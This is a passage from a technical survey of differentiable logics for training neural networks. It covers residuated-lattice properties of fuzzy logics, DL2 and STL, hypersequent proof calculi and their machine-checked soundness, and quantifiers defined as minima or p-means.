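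Varnai and Dimarogonas regard this behaviour as an advantage. Small increases are rewarded relatively more than very large ones, so the conjuncts tend to increase together instead of one becoming much larger than the rest. This may well suit some tasks. But this conjunction does not always satisfy the informal description of shadow-lifting, that a conjunction should increase whenever one of its conjuncts does.

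### Associativity, idempotence and shadow-lifting

The papers also disagree on whether a conjunction can be associative, idempotent and shadow-lifting. Affeldt and colleagues credit Varnai and Dimarogonas with a proof that it cannot, although the 2024 paper also calls the claim a conjecture. Ślusarz and colleagues had written that the proof fails within LDL, without saying where. One weak point is that Varnai and Dimarogonas compare two lists of unequal values, which their definition of shadow-lifting does not directly cover. A short argument shows that no conjunction can have all three properties if it is fully differentiable at ties, where its inputs are equal. Write $f(x, y)$ for the conjunction of two values, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ for its partial derivatives at $(p, p)$. Associativity means that $f(f(x, y), z) = f(x, f(y, z))$. Set $y = z = p$, so that the right-hand side becomes $f(x,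 p)$ by idempotence, and differentiate both sides with respect to $x$ at $p$. The result is $f_1^2 = f_1$, so $f_1$ is 0 or 1. Idempotence also means that $f(x, x) = x$, and differentiating this at $p$ gives $f_1 + f_2 = 1$. One of the two derivatives must therefore be 0, which contradicts shadow-lifting. The argument does not apply to the minimum, which is associative and idempotent but has no derivative at ties. It also leaves open whether a conjunction could have all three properties if it had partial derivatives at ties but was not fully differentiable there.

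## Algebra and proof calculi for differentiable logics, 2026

Associativity, idempotence and shadow-lifting conflict when a single conjunction must have all three, but a logic with two conjunctions can divide the properties between them. Logicians had studied such logics long before they were used to train neural networks. In a paper submitted in February 2026, Affeldt and colleagues fitted the differentiable logics into this older theory, which is part of the study of substructural logics. These logics lack some of the rules of ordinary proofs, such as the freedom to use an assumption twice. Ciabattoni, Galatos and Terui explain that the algebras that give these logics their meaning are residuated lattices.

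### Two conjunctions and an implication

A residuated lattice is a set of truth values with four operations, $\wedge$, $\vee$, $\odot$ and $\Rightarrow$. The operations $\wedge$ and $\vee$ must be commutative and associative, and they must absorb each other:

$$x \wedge (x \vee y) = x \qquad\qquad x \vee (x \wedge y) = x$$

It follows that $\wedge$ and $\vee$ are both idempotent. They also define an order, in which $x \le y$ means $x \wedge y = x$. On a line of numbers, the minimum and maximum satisfy these laws, as well as the distributive law, $x \wedge (y \vee z) \le (x \wedge y) \vee (x \wedge z)$, which Affeldt and colleagues add to the list.

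The other conjunction, $\odot$, must also be commutative and associative, but it need not be idempotent. It must have a unit, a value that leaves any other value unchanged when combined with it. In all the logics here, the unit is the top truth value, which is 1 in the fuzzy logics and 0 in DL2.

Implication is tied to $\odot$ by the residuation law:

$$x \odot y \le z \quad\text{exactly when}\quad y \le x \Rightarrow z$$

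The implication $x \Rightarrow z$ is the largest value whose combination with $x$ under $\odot$ does not exceed $z$, so $\odot$ determines implication.

In DL2, $\odot$ is addition and $p_0 \Rightarrow p_2$ has the value $-\max(p_0 - p_2, 0)$, which measures how much worse the conclusion fails than the premise. If $p_0 = -2$ and $p_2 = -3$, the implication has the value $-\max(1, 0) = -1$. The residuation law then requires $-2 + p_1 \le -3$ to hold exactly when $p_1 \le -1$, which it does.

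If the values are swapped, so that $p_0 = -3$ and $p_2 = -2$, the implication has the value 0. The inequality $-3 + p_1 \le -2$ would allow any $p_1$ up to 1, so the law holds here only because DL2 has no values above 0. The written proof by Affeldt and colleagues covers $p_0 = p_2$ and $p_0 > p_2$ but omits $p_0 < p_2$, the only case that needs this bound. A proof in Rocq has to include that case, because the interpretation maps formulas to arbitrary real numbers.

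In DL2, the conjunction $\wedge$ gives the worst failure among the requirements, and $\odot$ gives the total. If two comparisons fail by 1 and by 2, their $\wedge$ is −2 and their $\odot$ is −3. The two conjunctions agree in ordinary logic, because the minimum and the product of two numbers are equal when each is 0 or 1. The choice of conjunction also changes implication. If the residuation law used the minimum instead of addition, $-2 \Rightarrow -3$ would be −3 instead of −1.

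### Connectives redefined since 2024

Results from 2024 and 2026 can look contradictory because the same names stand for different functions. Most of the 2024 conjunctions became $\odot$, which is only a change of notation, but the changes to negation and the additions to DL2 are substantive.

In a residuated lattice with a bottom value $\bot$, the natural negation of $a$ is $a \Rightarrow \bot$, the largest value $y$ that gives $\bot$ when combined with $a$. In product logic, $y$ must satisfy $a \cdot y = 0$. If $a$ is positive, this forces $y = 0$, so every value except 0 has the negation 0. Gödel's minimum gives the same rule. In Łukasiewicz's logic, $y$ must satisfy $a + y - 1 \le 0$, so the negation is $1 - a$. The rules of 2026 are as follows, where $r$ is the parameter of Yager's logic written as $p$ in earlier sections.

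| Logic | $a \odot b$ | $a \Rightarrow b$ if $a > b$ | $\neg a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | $\min(a, b)$ | $b$ | 1 if $a = 0$, otherwise 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(a + b - 1, 0)$ | $1 - a + b$ | $1 - a$ |
| Yager | $\max(1 - ((1-a)^r + (1-b)^r)^{1/r}, 0)$ | $1 - ((1-b)^r - (1-a)^r)^{1/r}$ | $1 - (1 - (1-a)^r)^{1/r}$ |
| Product | $ab$ | $b/a$ | 1 if $a = 0$, otherwise 0 |
| DL2 | $a + b$ | $b - a$ | none |
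| STL_∞ | $\min(a, b)$ | $b$ | $-a$ |

If $a \le b$, the implication has the top value in every logic. In STL_∞, the limit of the STL-style logic, this value is $\infty$.

In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues defined negation as $1 - a$ in all four fuzzy logics. The definition has since changed in Gödel's, Yager's and product logic. For example, the negation of 0.5 was 0.5 in all three, and is now 0 in Gödel's and product logic and about 0.13 in Yager's with $r = 2$. DL2 had only its sum and signed product in 2024, and has since gained the minimum, the maximum and an implication.

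For training, the new negation in Gödel's logic and product logic is worse than the $1 - a$ that van Krieken and colleagues used, which has a slope. The new negation is flat except for a jump at 0, so a negated requirement provides no useful gradient. One could instead keep $1 - a$ and define implication as "not $a$, or $b$", which the fuzzy-logic literature calls an S-implication. Affeldt and colleagues tried some definitions of this kind and found that residuation does not always hold. In product logic, for instance, that implication gives "if $p$ then $p$" the value 0.75 when $p$ is 0.5, while the residuation law requires 1.

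One of the printed definitions seems not to have been updated after the change to negation. Affeldt and colleagues state that Yager's logic has a monoidal dual, which means that negation turns $\odot$ into $\oplus$ and back. But the printed $\oplus$, $\min((a^r + b^r)^{1/r}, 1)$, fits the old negation. Under the new one, with $r = 2$ and $a = b = 0.5$, $\neg(a \odot b)$ is about 0.29 and $\neg a \oplus \neg b$ is about 0.19. Either the Rocq file defines one of these connectives differently, or the checked theorem covers less than the printed one.

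### Which logics satisfy which laws

The table gives the 2026 results. "Involutive negation" means that $\neg\neg a = a$ and that negation exchanges $\wedge$ and $\vee$. STL_ν is the STL-style logic with its parameter $\nu$ fixed at a finite value.

| Logic | Residuated lattice | $\neg a = a \Rightarrow \bot$ | Involutive negation | Monoidal dual | Idempotent $\odot$ | Shadow-lifting | Sound calculus |
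|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Łukasiewicz | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Yager | yes | yes | yes | yes, as stated | no | no | unknown |
| Product | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| DL2 | yes | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| STL_ν | no | no | yes | no $\odot$ | no $\odot$ | yes | none proposed |
| STL_∞ | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes, without negation |

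Affeldt and colleagues also checked several of the failures in Rocq. For Gödel's logic and product logic, they prove that some formula differs in value from its double negation. For example, the comparison 5 ≤ 3 has the value 0.75, but its double negation has the value 1. In an overview in the same paper, they describe negation as involutive in all the fuzzy logics, but the checked counterexamples refute this for Gödel's logic and product logic. For STL_∞, they prove that some formula's negation differs in value from "the formula implies false". For example, if a formula has the value 2, its negation has the value −2, but the implication has the value $-\infty$.

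Several of the table's seven rows have the same or nearly the same algebra. Affeldt and colleagues note that Yager's logic is isomorphic to Łukasiewicz's, meaning that relabelling each truth value $a$ as $1 - (1-a)^r$ turns one into the other. DL2 and product logic are related in the same way. The exponential function sends DL2's values to the numbers above 0 and up to 1, its addition to multiplication, and its implication to $b/a$. For example, DL2 combines −1 and −2 into −3, and product logic combines the corresponding values into $e^{-1} \cdot e^{-2} = e^{-3}$, or $0.368 \times 0.135 = 0.050$. Apart from $\oplus$, DL2 with its new connectives is therefore algebraically the same as product logic without the value 0. Similarly, STL_∞ has Gödel's connectives, apart from negation, over a larger range of values.

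This leaves the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product algebras. Fuzzy logicians treat these three as fundamental because every continuous t-norm can be constructed from them, as Metcalfe, Olivetti and Gabbay note in *Sequent and Hypersequent Calculi for Abelian and Łukasiewicz Logics*. The logics from machine learning therefore add no new residuated lattice. They differ from the older logics in their slopes and in how they turn comparisons into truth values, which the lattice laws don't cover.

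### From STL_ν to STL_∞

STL_ν is the exception, because its conjunction is not associative and so cannot serve as either conjunction of a residuated lattice. Affeldt and colleagues bring it into the theory through a limit. They prove that, as $\nu$ grows without bound,

$$\lim_{\nu \to \infty} \text{and}(a_1, \dots, a_M) = \min(a_1, \dots, a_M)$$

Suppose the smallest conjunct is positive and occurs $k$ times. Each of those $k$ copies has the weight 1, and every larger conjunct has the weight $w_i = e^{-\nu \tilde a_i}$, where $\tilde a_i$ is its relative distance from the smallest. Splitting the sums accordingly gives

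$$\text{and}(a_1, \dots, a_M) = \frac{k\, a_{\min} + \sum_{a_i > a_{\min}} w_i\, a_i}{k + \sum_{a_i > a_{\min}} w_i}$$

Since $\tilde a_i$ is positive for the larger conjuncts, their weights tend to 0, and the fraction tends to $k\, a_{\min} / k = a_{\min}$. The same argument works for a negative minimum. If the minimum is 0, the conjunction is 0 for every $\nu$. For the conjuncts 1 and 2, the value is 1.27 at $\nu = 1$, 1.05 at $\nu = 3$ and 1.00005 at $\nu = 10$.

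This proof takes a few lines on paper but more work in Rocq, where each smaller limit needs its own proof that it exists, often under conditions such as positivity, and where the library lacked facts about minima of whole lists. Affeldt and colleagues left out the matching result for disjunction. It follows directly, because disjunction in this logic is the negation of a conjunction of negations, and negating the minimum of negated values gives the maximum.

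The conjunction gets closer to the minimum as $\nu$ grows. For two positive conjuncts, it exceeds the smaller value by at most about $0.28/\nu$ of that value. At $\nu = 3$, the setting in the published robot experiments, this bound is 9%.

At the limit, the conjunction remains idempotent, becomes associative and gains a matching implication, but it loses shadow-lifting, which STL_ν has for every finite $\nu$. Affeldt and colleagues suggest that $\nu$ could be used to switch between a continuous logic for training and a discrete one for reasoning. Between them, STL_ν and STL_∞ have every property in the table except a negation equal to $a \Rightarrow \bot$, although the calculus for STL_∞ leaves negation out. But no single value of $\nu$ combines these properties, so a law proved for STL_∞ holds only approximately for the loss that training would use.

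STL_∞ also needs the values $\infty$ and $-\infty$, since no real number is the unit of the minimum on the real line. A comparison always has a finite value (for example, $3 \le 5$ has the value 2), but an implication between two comparisons can have the top value $\infty$.

### Sequents and hypersequents

A proof calculus is a set of rules for deriving formulas without computing their numerical values. In 2023 Ślusarz and colleagues compared all the logics against one standard calculus, LJ. In 2026 Affeldt and colleagues instead used a separate calculus for each logic except Yager's and STL_ν, with rules that fit that logic's numerical values.

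The calculi again work with sequents, which have a list of formulas on each side of the sign $\vdash$. For DL2, Affeldt and colleagues combine each side with $\odot$, so a sequent holds if the sum on the left is at most the sum on the right:

$$q_1, \dots, q_n \vdash p_1, \dots, p_m \quad\text{means}\quad [\![ q_1 ]\!] + \dots + [\![ q_n ]\!] \;\le\; [\![ p_1 ]\!] + \dots + [\![ p_m ]\!]$$

An empty side counts as 0, so $\vdash p$ means that $p$ has the value 0 and is true.

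Single sequents cannot express everything one wants. Of any two numbers, one is at most the other, so for all formulas $p$ and $q$ either $p \vdash q$ or $q \vdash p$ holds. But neither holds for every $p$ and $q$, so neither can be a general theorem. A hypersequent, which Avron and Pottinger introduced independently, is a list of sequents separated by bars, and it holds if at least one of them does. The fact about two numbers then becomes

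$$p \vdash q \;\mid\; q \vdash p$$

If $p$ has value −2 and $q$ has value −3, the left sequent fails and the right one holds.

Hypersequents make a large difference in substructural logic generally. Logicians prefer cut-free calculi, in which a proof never needs an unrelated lemma. According to *Hypersequent Calculi Have Ackermannian Complexity* (2026), most extensions of one standard substructural logic have no cut-free sequent calculus, but infinitely many have a cut-free hypersequent calculus.

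Such calculi already existed for the fuzzy logics. Affeldt and colleagues gave the first machine-checked soundness proofs for the calculi of Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic. They also derived rules for connectives that the published calculi leave out, except for $\oplus$ in product logic, which is not definable from the other connectives. A calculus is sound here if every hypersequent it derives contains at least one sequent that holds.

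For Łukasiewicz's logic, the printed meaning of a sequent makes this harder to prove than it looks. It combines each side with $\odot$, whose value cannot fall below 0. One rule of the calculus splits a sequent in two:

$$\frac{Q_1, Q_2 \vdash P_1, P_2}{Q_1 \vdash P_1 \;\mid\; Q_2 \vdash P_2}$$

Let both formulas on the left have the value 0.5 and both on the right 0.4. The upper sequent then holds, because it amounts to $0 \le 0$, while both lower ones amount to $0.5 \le 0.4$ and fail. A direct induction over the rules therefore fails at this step. Metcalfe and colleagues avoid the problem by shifting the truth values to the range from −1 to 0 and adding them with no lower limit. The upper sequent then amounts to $-1 \le -1.2$, which is false, so the rule no longer leads from a true sequent to a false one. Soundness in this sense implies soundness in the printed sense, since cutting both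 sums off at −1 cannot reverse an inequality. The printed theorem is therefore correct, but its proof has to establish this stronger form of soundness.

### The calculus for DL2

DL2 had no proof calculus before. The rules that Affeldt and colleagues propose include these four. Capital letters stand for lists of formulas, and any other sequents in a hypersequent carry over unchanged, so they do not appear here:

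$$\frac{X \vdash Y}{X, Z \vdash Y}\ (\text{W}) \qquad\qquad \frac{X, p, q \vdash Y}{X, p \odot q \vdash Y}\ (\text{L}\odot)$$

$$\frac{X \vdash Y \qquad X, p \vdash q, Y}{X \vdash p \Rightarrow q, Y}\ (\text{R}\Rightarrow)$$

$$\frac{X_1, Z_1 \vdash Y_1 \qquad X_2, Z_2 \vdash Y_2}{X_1, X_2 \vdash Y_1 \;\mid\; Z_1, Z_2 \vdash Y_2}\ (\text{COM})$$

Weakening (W), which adds assumptions on the left, is sound because DL2's values are never positive, so extra assumptions cannot raise the sum. L⊙ replaces a comma with $\odot$, and both mean addition. By the premises of R⇒, the sum of $X$ is at most the sum of $Y$, and also at most that sum plus $q - p$. It is therefore at most the smaller of the two, which is the sum of $Y$ plus the value of the implication.

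The communication rule (COM) exchanges assumptions between two sequents. Write the same letters for the sums of the lists. If $X_2 \le Z_1$, then $X_1 + X_2 \le X_1 + Z_1 \le Y_1$, and the left-hand sequent below the line holds. Otherwise $Z_1 < X_2$, so $Z_1 + Z_2 < X_2 + Z_2 \le Y_2$, and the right-hand one holds. Applied to the trivial sequents $q \vdash q$ and $p \vdash p$, the rule gives $p \vdash q \mid q \vdash p$ in one step. From there the rules for implication and disjunction lead to

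$$\vdash (p \Rightarrow q) \vee (q \Rightarrow p)$$

a law called prelinearity.

DL2 has no contraction, the rule that would reduce two copies of an assumption to one, because a violated requirement counts each time it occurs. If $p$ has the value −1, the sequent $p, p \vdash p \odot p$ means $-2 \le -2$, which is true. Contraction would turn it into $p \vdash p \odot p$, which means $-1 \le -2$ and is false.

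There are no rules for false or negation either, because DL2 has no lowest value. Affeldt and colleagues remark that negation would be easy to obtain if $\bot$ were clearly defined. But it would not be of much use, because if $\bot$ were $-\infty$, $p \Rightarrow \bot$ would be $-\infty$ for every finite $p$, whether $p$ was true or false. Affeldt and colleagues also leave out $\oplus$, DL2's original disjunction, because it is not dual to $\odot$.

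The soundness theorem for DL2 is that every hypersequent derivable in this calculus contains at least one sequent whose left-hand sum is at most its right-hand sum. In particular, if the calculus derives $\vdash p$, then $p$ has the value 0. The proof goes rule by rule, like the argument for COM. It was easier to formalise than the proofs for the fuzzy logics because DL2's values only have to be added and compared.

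Affeldt and colleagues do not prove the converse, completeness. They prove what they call weak completeness, which means that the calculus derives the residuated-lattice laws for $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\odot$, namely the lattice laws, distributivity, and the associativity and unit laws of $\odot$. They leave out residuation, which they regard as a property of the numbers. But residuation is the only residuated-lattice law that involves implication, so a calculus whose rules for implication were far too weak could still be weakly complete in this sense.

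The calculus cannot be fully complete as long as formulas contain comparisons. It has rules for the connectives but none for arithmetic, so it cannot derive $\vdash 3 \le 5$, although this formula has the value 0. If it could, the same steps would derive $\vdash 5 \le 3$, because no rule depends on the numbers in a comparison.

A fairer test treats the comparisons as unknowns that can take any value up to 0, and a complete method for it already exists. Metcalfe and colleagues give a sound and complete hypersequent calculus for abelian logic, whose values are all the real numbers, with addition, minimum and maximum. One can translate DL2 into this logic by replacing each unknown $q$ with $\min(q, 0)$ and each implication $a \Rightarrow b$ with $\min(b - a, 0)$, which they also define. A DL2 formula built with $\wedge$, $\vee$, $\odot$ and $\Rightarrow$ then has the value 0 for all values of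 its unknowns exactly when the calculus derives its translation. They also provide a version in which every proof search terminates. Whether the 2026 rules for DL2 derive all the same formulas remains open.

### STL_∞, and why STL_ν has no calculus

In STL_∞ a sequent holds if the minimum on the left is at most the maximum on the right. Both conjunctions are the minimum, so repeating an assumption changes nothing and contraction is sound. Affeldt and colleagues take most of the other rules from Gödel's logic, including those for implication:

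$$\frac{X \vdash p \qquad X, q \vdash Y}{X, p \Rightarrow q \vdash Y} \qquad\qquad \frac{X, p \vdash q}{X \vdash p \Rightarrow q}$$

The calculus leaves out negation because the standard rules for it, which would let one derive anything from $p$ and $\neg p$, are unsound here. If $p$ has the value 2, the minimum of $p$ and $\neg p$ is −2, so a conclusion with the value −5 does not follow.

For the language without negation, Affeldt and colleagues prove that every derivable hypersequent contains at least one sequent that holds in STL_∞, and that the calculus is weakly complete. The mathematics is close to that for Gödel's logic, but the Rocq proof took more work because the automatic commands for inequalities do not work with infinite values, so they had to prove each set of inequalities by hand. Completeness may be easy to prove. Without negation, STL_∞ is Gödel's logic with relabelled values,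 so the known completeness theorem for Gödel's logic should carry over as far as the rules agree.

The same reasoning shows that Łukasiewicz's calculus is sound for Yager's logic, which is Łukasiewicz's logic with relabelled values. Affeldt and colleagues list Yager's logic as having no known calculus, and they suspect that it may not have one because, by their calculation, prelinearity fails. For two formulas with the value 0.5 and $r = 2$, they calculate about 0.86 instead of 1. However, the expression they print comes to 0.71, and it uses a different implication from the one in their definition of the logic. Under that definition, prelinearity holds because at least one of $p \Rightarrow q$ and $q \Rightarrow p$ always has the value 1.

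Affeldt and colleagues propose no calculus for STL_ν. Its conjunction is not associative, so they expect that a calculus would need a rather different approach. A sequent joins its formulas with commas and does not record how they are grouped. The rule L⊙ replaces two of these formulas with their conjunction, which in STL_ν can change the value of the whole. Affeldt and colleagues mention the non-associative Lambek calculus, a logic from linguistics in which grouping matters, as a possible model.

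That calculus still relies on residuation, which requires a conjunction that never falls when one of its inputs rises. Suppose $y \le y'$. Since $x \odot y' \le x \odot y'$, the residuation law gives $y' \le x \Rightarrow (x \odot y')$. Then $y \le x \Rightarrow (x \odot y')$ as well, and applying the law in reverse gives $x \odot y \le x \odot y'$. The STL_ν conjunction violates this requirement because raising the larger of two conjuncts can lower the result, so no implication can satisfy the residuation law for it, even if one gives up associativity.

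### Product logic and DL2 as candidates

Affeldt and colleagues conclude that a logic meant to combine the three traditions should at least be a residuated lattice, satisfy shadow-lifting and have a sound calculus. They find two logics promising by this standard, product logic and DL2, which are the only ones with a "yes" in all three columns of the summary table. Gödel's, Łukasiewicz's and Yager's logics and STL_∞ lack shadow-lifting, and STL_ν is not a residuated lattice.

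DL2 and product logic are closely related, because DL2's values are the logarithms of product logic's. Minimising the DL2 loss for a $\odot$ of several formulas amounts to maximising the logarithm of a product. In practice, the two differ in their slopes, which can become tiny in product logic but are always 1 in DL2.

In both logics, only $\odot$ has shadow-lifting. Their $\wedge$ is the minimum, which lacks it, so a specification written with $\wedge$ has the same training behaviour as in Gödel's logic. But repeating a requirement with $\odot$ changes its weight.

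The three columns also omit soundness relative to ordinary truth. Both logics lose it in their full 2026 languages, product logic because of its new negation and DL2 because of its new implication. Both regain it if formulas use only comparisons, $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\odot$, provided comparisons are scaled correctly in product logic. But this restriction excludes implication, the connective for which the residuation law was needed.

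## Quantifiers, from the 2023 proposal to the 2026 formalisation

The 2024 soundness theorems and the 2026 proof calculi cover only formulas without "for all" or "there exists", because Affeldt and colleagues left the quantifiers out of the Coq core. But the robustness requirement begins with "for all $\mathbf{x}$". The 2023 version of LDL gave quantified formulas a numerical value, though its printed definition reduces that value to 0 for practically every formula. A newer approach replaces the worst case with a kind of average, and Marulanda-Giraldo and colleagues are formalising it in Rocq.

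### Why "for all inputs" is hard to turn into a loss

The obvious value for "for all $\mathbf{x}$, $\varphi(\mathbf{x})$" is the smallest value that $\varphi$ takes, because a universal statement is only as true as its worst instance. If there are only a few inputs, one can compute this minimum by checking each one. If the inputs are all the images within ε of a given image $\mathbf{v}$, one has to find the global minimum of a function of 784 variables that may have many local minima. A search that stops before reaching the global minimum returns a value that is too high, which makes the network look better than it is.

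The alternatives also have problems. Adding up the violations, as DL2's conjunction does, gives no finite total if infinitely many inputs fail by the same amount. An average is easy to estimate from a sample, but a bad input may barely change it when there are many good ones.

Practitioners currently search for the worst input with projected gradient descent, as Fischer and colleagues did. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) interpret "for all $\mathbf{x}$ in the box around $\mathbf{v}$" as the largest loss in that box. Their training objective averages over training examples $\mathbf{v}$ and takes the worst case over altered inputs $\mathbf{x}$. LDL's 2023 definition applied both operations to $\mathbf{x}$.

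### Finite quantifiers

The value of a quantified formula in LDL depends on the type of its variable. If the variable ranges over Booleans or the positions in a vector, the quantifier is finite, and LDL expands "for all" into a repeated conjunction and "there exists" into a repeated disjunction. The robustness example by Ślusarz and colleagues uses such a quantifier to express that two images are close, requiring the difference at each of the 784 pixels to lie between −ε and ε.

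The value of this long conjunction depends heavily on the logic. If ten pixels each miss their range by 0.1, DL2 adds up the violations and gives −1, whereas a minimum would give −0.1. Among the fuzzy logics, if every pixel's condition has the value 0.99, the conjunction is 0.99 in Gödel's logic, about 0.0004 in product logic and 0 in Łukasiewicz's.

### The minimised expectation

A quantifier over real numbers or vectors is infinite, and here Ślusarz and colleagues use probability. They assign the variable a random variable $\mathbf{X}$, which represents the distribution that the inputs come from. Let $\rho$ be its density and $g(\mathbf{x})$ the value of the formula after the quantifier. The ordinary expectation of $g$ is the integral of $\rho(\mathbf{x})\,g(\mathbf{x})$ over all inputs. Ślusarz and colleagues integrate only over a ball around the point $\mathbf{x}_{\min}$ where $g$ is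 smallest, and let the ball shrink:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\min}[g(\mathbf{X})] = \lim_{\gamma \to 0} \int_{\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_{\min}\| \le \gamma} \rho(\mathbf{x})\, g(\mathbf{x})\, d\mathbf{x}$$

This minimised expectation is the value of "for all". "There exists" uses the point where $g$ is largest.

Ślusarz and colleagues meant the definition to include DL2's training method as a special case. In that method, Fischer and colleagues search the box around $\mathbf{v}$ for the worst perturbation, which Ślusarz and colleagues identify with the global minimum, and then adjust the weights to lower an expected loss. Ślusarz and colleagues considered using only the minimum, but thought this would not generalise DL2's implementation or other optimisation methods. They also rejected the solution used in Logic Tensor Networks, an earlier system in which each variable ranges over a finite list of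 numbers, because a loss should reflect the unknown distribution behind the data.

A simple example shows that the printed definition doesn't work. Let $X$ be uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1, so that its density is 1, and let $g(x) = x + 1$. The minimum is 1, at $x = 0$. The part of the ball that lies in the range runs from 0 to γ, and

$$\int_0^\gamma (x + 1)\, dx = \gamma + \frac{\gamma^2}{2}$$

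which tends to 0 instead of 1. The integral shrinks because the ball contains less and less probability. Dividing by that probability, which is γ, turns the integral into an average over the ball:

| γ | Integral | Integral divided by the ball's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.01005 | 1.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010005 | 1.0005 |

The same thing happens whenever the density is bounded and $g$ is bounded near its minimum, because the integral is then at most a constant times the volume of the ball. Every density the paper allows is bounded, since its values lie between 0 and 1. Taken literally, the definition therefore gives the value 0 to practically every formula that begins with an infinite quantifier ("for all" or "there exists").

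In DL2, 0 means true, but if $x$ ranges from 0 to 1, the false statement "for all $x$, $x \le 0.5$" has the value 0. In Gödel's logic, 0 means completely false, yet the true statement "for all $x$, $3 \le 5$" has the value 0 and its false negation has the value 1. Both examples contradict soundness theorems in the same paper. Ślusarz and colleagues almost certainly intended the version with the division.

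That version gives $g(\mathbf{x}_{\min})$, provided that $g$ is continuous there and every ball around $\mathbf{x}_{\min}$ has positive probability. If $\mathbf{X}$ is spread over the box around $\mathbf{v}$, this is the value at DL2's worst perturbation, as intended. But it is also the plain minimum that Ślusarz and colleagues had set aside, since the distribution now determines only which inputs are included, not how they are weighted. The minimum must still be restricted to possible inputs, because $x + 1$, for example, has no minimum over all real numbers.

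The paper's worked example, which translates robustness into DL2, has a separate problem. DL2 rewrites "if $\mathbf{x}$ is close to $\mathbf{v}$, the outputs are close" as "$\mathbf{x}$ is not close to $\mathbf{v}$, or the outputs are close". The printed loss leaves out the "not", so the statement holds for every $\mathbf{x}$ in the box whatever the network does.

Restoring the "not" gives the right meaning but a useless loss. Being close requires all of 1,568 comparisons to hold, two for each pixel, so "not close" is a disjunction of 1,568 comparisons. DL2 multiplies the penalties in a disjunction. If a pixel differs from its counterpart by $d$, with $|d| < \varepsilon$, its two penalties are $\varepsilon + d$ and $\varepsilon - d$, and their product is at most $\varepsilon^2$. With ε = 0.1, the penalty for a bad output is multiplied by at most $0.1^{1568}$. Double-precision arithmetic cannot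 represent positive numbers below about $10^{-324}$, so the result is 0 and training receives no signal. Fischer and colleagues avoid the problem by using projection to keep $\mathbf{x}$ inside the box, so the premise never enters the loss.

### Quantifiers and conjunction

In ordinary logic, "every input satisfies $A$ and $B$" means the same as "every input satisfies $A$, and every input satisfies $B$". Ślusarz and colleagues call the numerical version of this law quantifier commutativity:

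$$[\![ \forall x.\ (A \wedge B) ]\!] = [\![ (\forall x.\ A) \wedge (\forall x.\ B) ]\!]$$

Suppose that "for all" is the minimum and that only two inputs are possible:

| | First input | Second input | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| $B$ | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| $A + B$ | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| $\min(A, B)$ | −3 | −4 | −4 |

With DL2's addition as the conjunction, the left-hand side of the law is −4 and the right-hand side is −4 + (−3) = −7. They differ because the two conditions fail worst at different inputs. With the minimum, both sides are −4, since the smallest of the four original entries is the same whether one searches by row or by column. This is why Gödel's logic is the only one that Ślusarz and colleagues list as having the property. In the 2026 version of DL2, $\wedge$ is now the minimum, so it also has the property, but $\odot$ does not.

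The failure in DL2 doesn't affect soundness, because each form of the requirement is 0 exactly when both conditions hold for every input. It does affect training, because one form penalises a single bad input and the other penalises a separate bad input for each condition.

DL2's finite quantifier, by contrast, does commute with addition, because it also adds over the inputs, and both sides equal −7. The finite and infinite rules therefore assign different values to "for all" even on the same two inputs. Replacing an infinite quantifier with a finite one over an increasingly fine grid of points would not bring the values closer, because the extra points add more penalties.

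### Averages as quantifiers

Ślusarz and colleagues left the search for quantifiers that commute with the connectives as an open challenge. Capucci (2024), in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*, proposed a family of quantifiers that lie between an average and a minimum or maximum. His truth values run from 0 to infinity. Negation turns $a$ into $1/a$, the implication from $a$ to $b$ is $b/a$, and one natural choice is to count values of at least 1 as true. For a positive number $p$ and a function $f$ of a random input, the quantifiers are

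$$\exists^p f = \left(\mathbb{E}[f^p]\right)^{1/p} \qquad\qquad \forall^p f = \left(\mathbb{E}[f^{-p}]\right)^{-1/p}$$

These expressions are known as $p$-means. At $p = 1$, "there exists" is the ordinary average and "for all" is the harmonic mean. Suppose that two inputs are equally likely and have the values 1 and 4:

| | $p = 1$ | $p = 10$ | $p \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| For all | 1.6 | 1.07 | 1 |
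| There exists | 2.5 | 3.73 | 4 |

As $p$ grows, "for all" approaches the essential infimum, which is the smallest value, ignoring any that occur with probability 0. If $f$ is continuous, this is the ordinary infimum over the inputs that can occur. The corrected definition from 2023 is therefore the limit of this family. For finite $p$, the distribution affects the value, as Ślusarz and colleagues wanted.

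Several laws of ordinary quantifiers hold exactly for every $p$. For example, "every $x$ with property $b$ leads to $a$" should mean the same as "if some $x$ has property $b$, then $a$", and indeed

$$\forall^p x.\ \frac{a}{b(x)} = \left(\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{b(x)^p}{a^p}\right]\right)^{-1/p} = \frac{a}{\left(\mathbb{E}[b(x)^p]\right)^{1/p}} = \frac{a}{\exists^p x.\ b(x)}$$

Capucci also points out that machine learning already uses such a quantifier. The value of "for all $s$, $f(s)$ implies $f(x)$" at $p = 1$ is $f(x)$ divided by the mean of $f$, which is the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities. Replacing the mean with a minimum gives a test of whether $f(x)$ is the largest score.

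Quantifier commutativity depends on the conjunction. It fails for multiplication, but it holds if one combines two values as $(a^{-p} + b^{-p})^{-1/p}$ with the same $p$ as in the quantifier. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

$$\left(\mathbb{E}[f^{-p} + g^{-p}]\right)^{-1/p} = \left(\mathbb{E}[f^{-p}] + \mathbb{E}[g^{-p}]\right)^{-1/p}$$

The left-hand side quantifies the conjunction, and the right-hand side combines the two quantified formulas. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) uses this conjunction in its own logic. The conjunction is associative, and for finite positive values it increases whenever either conjunct does. It is not idempotent, since combining $a$ with itself gives $2^{-1/p}a$.

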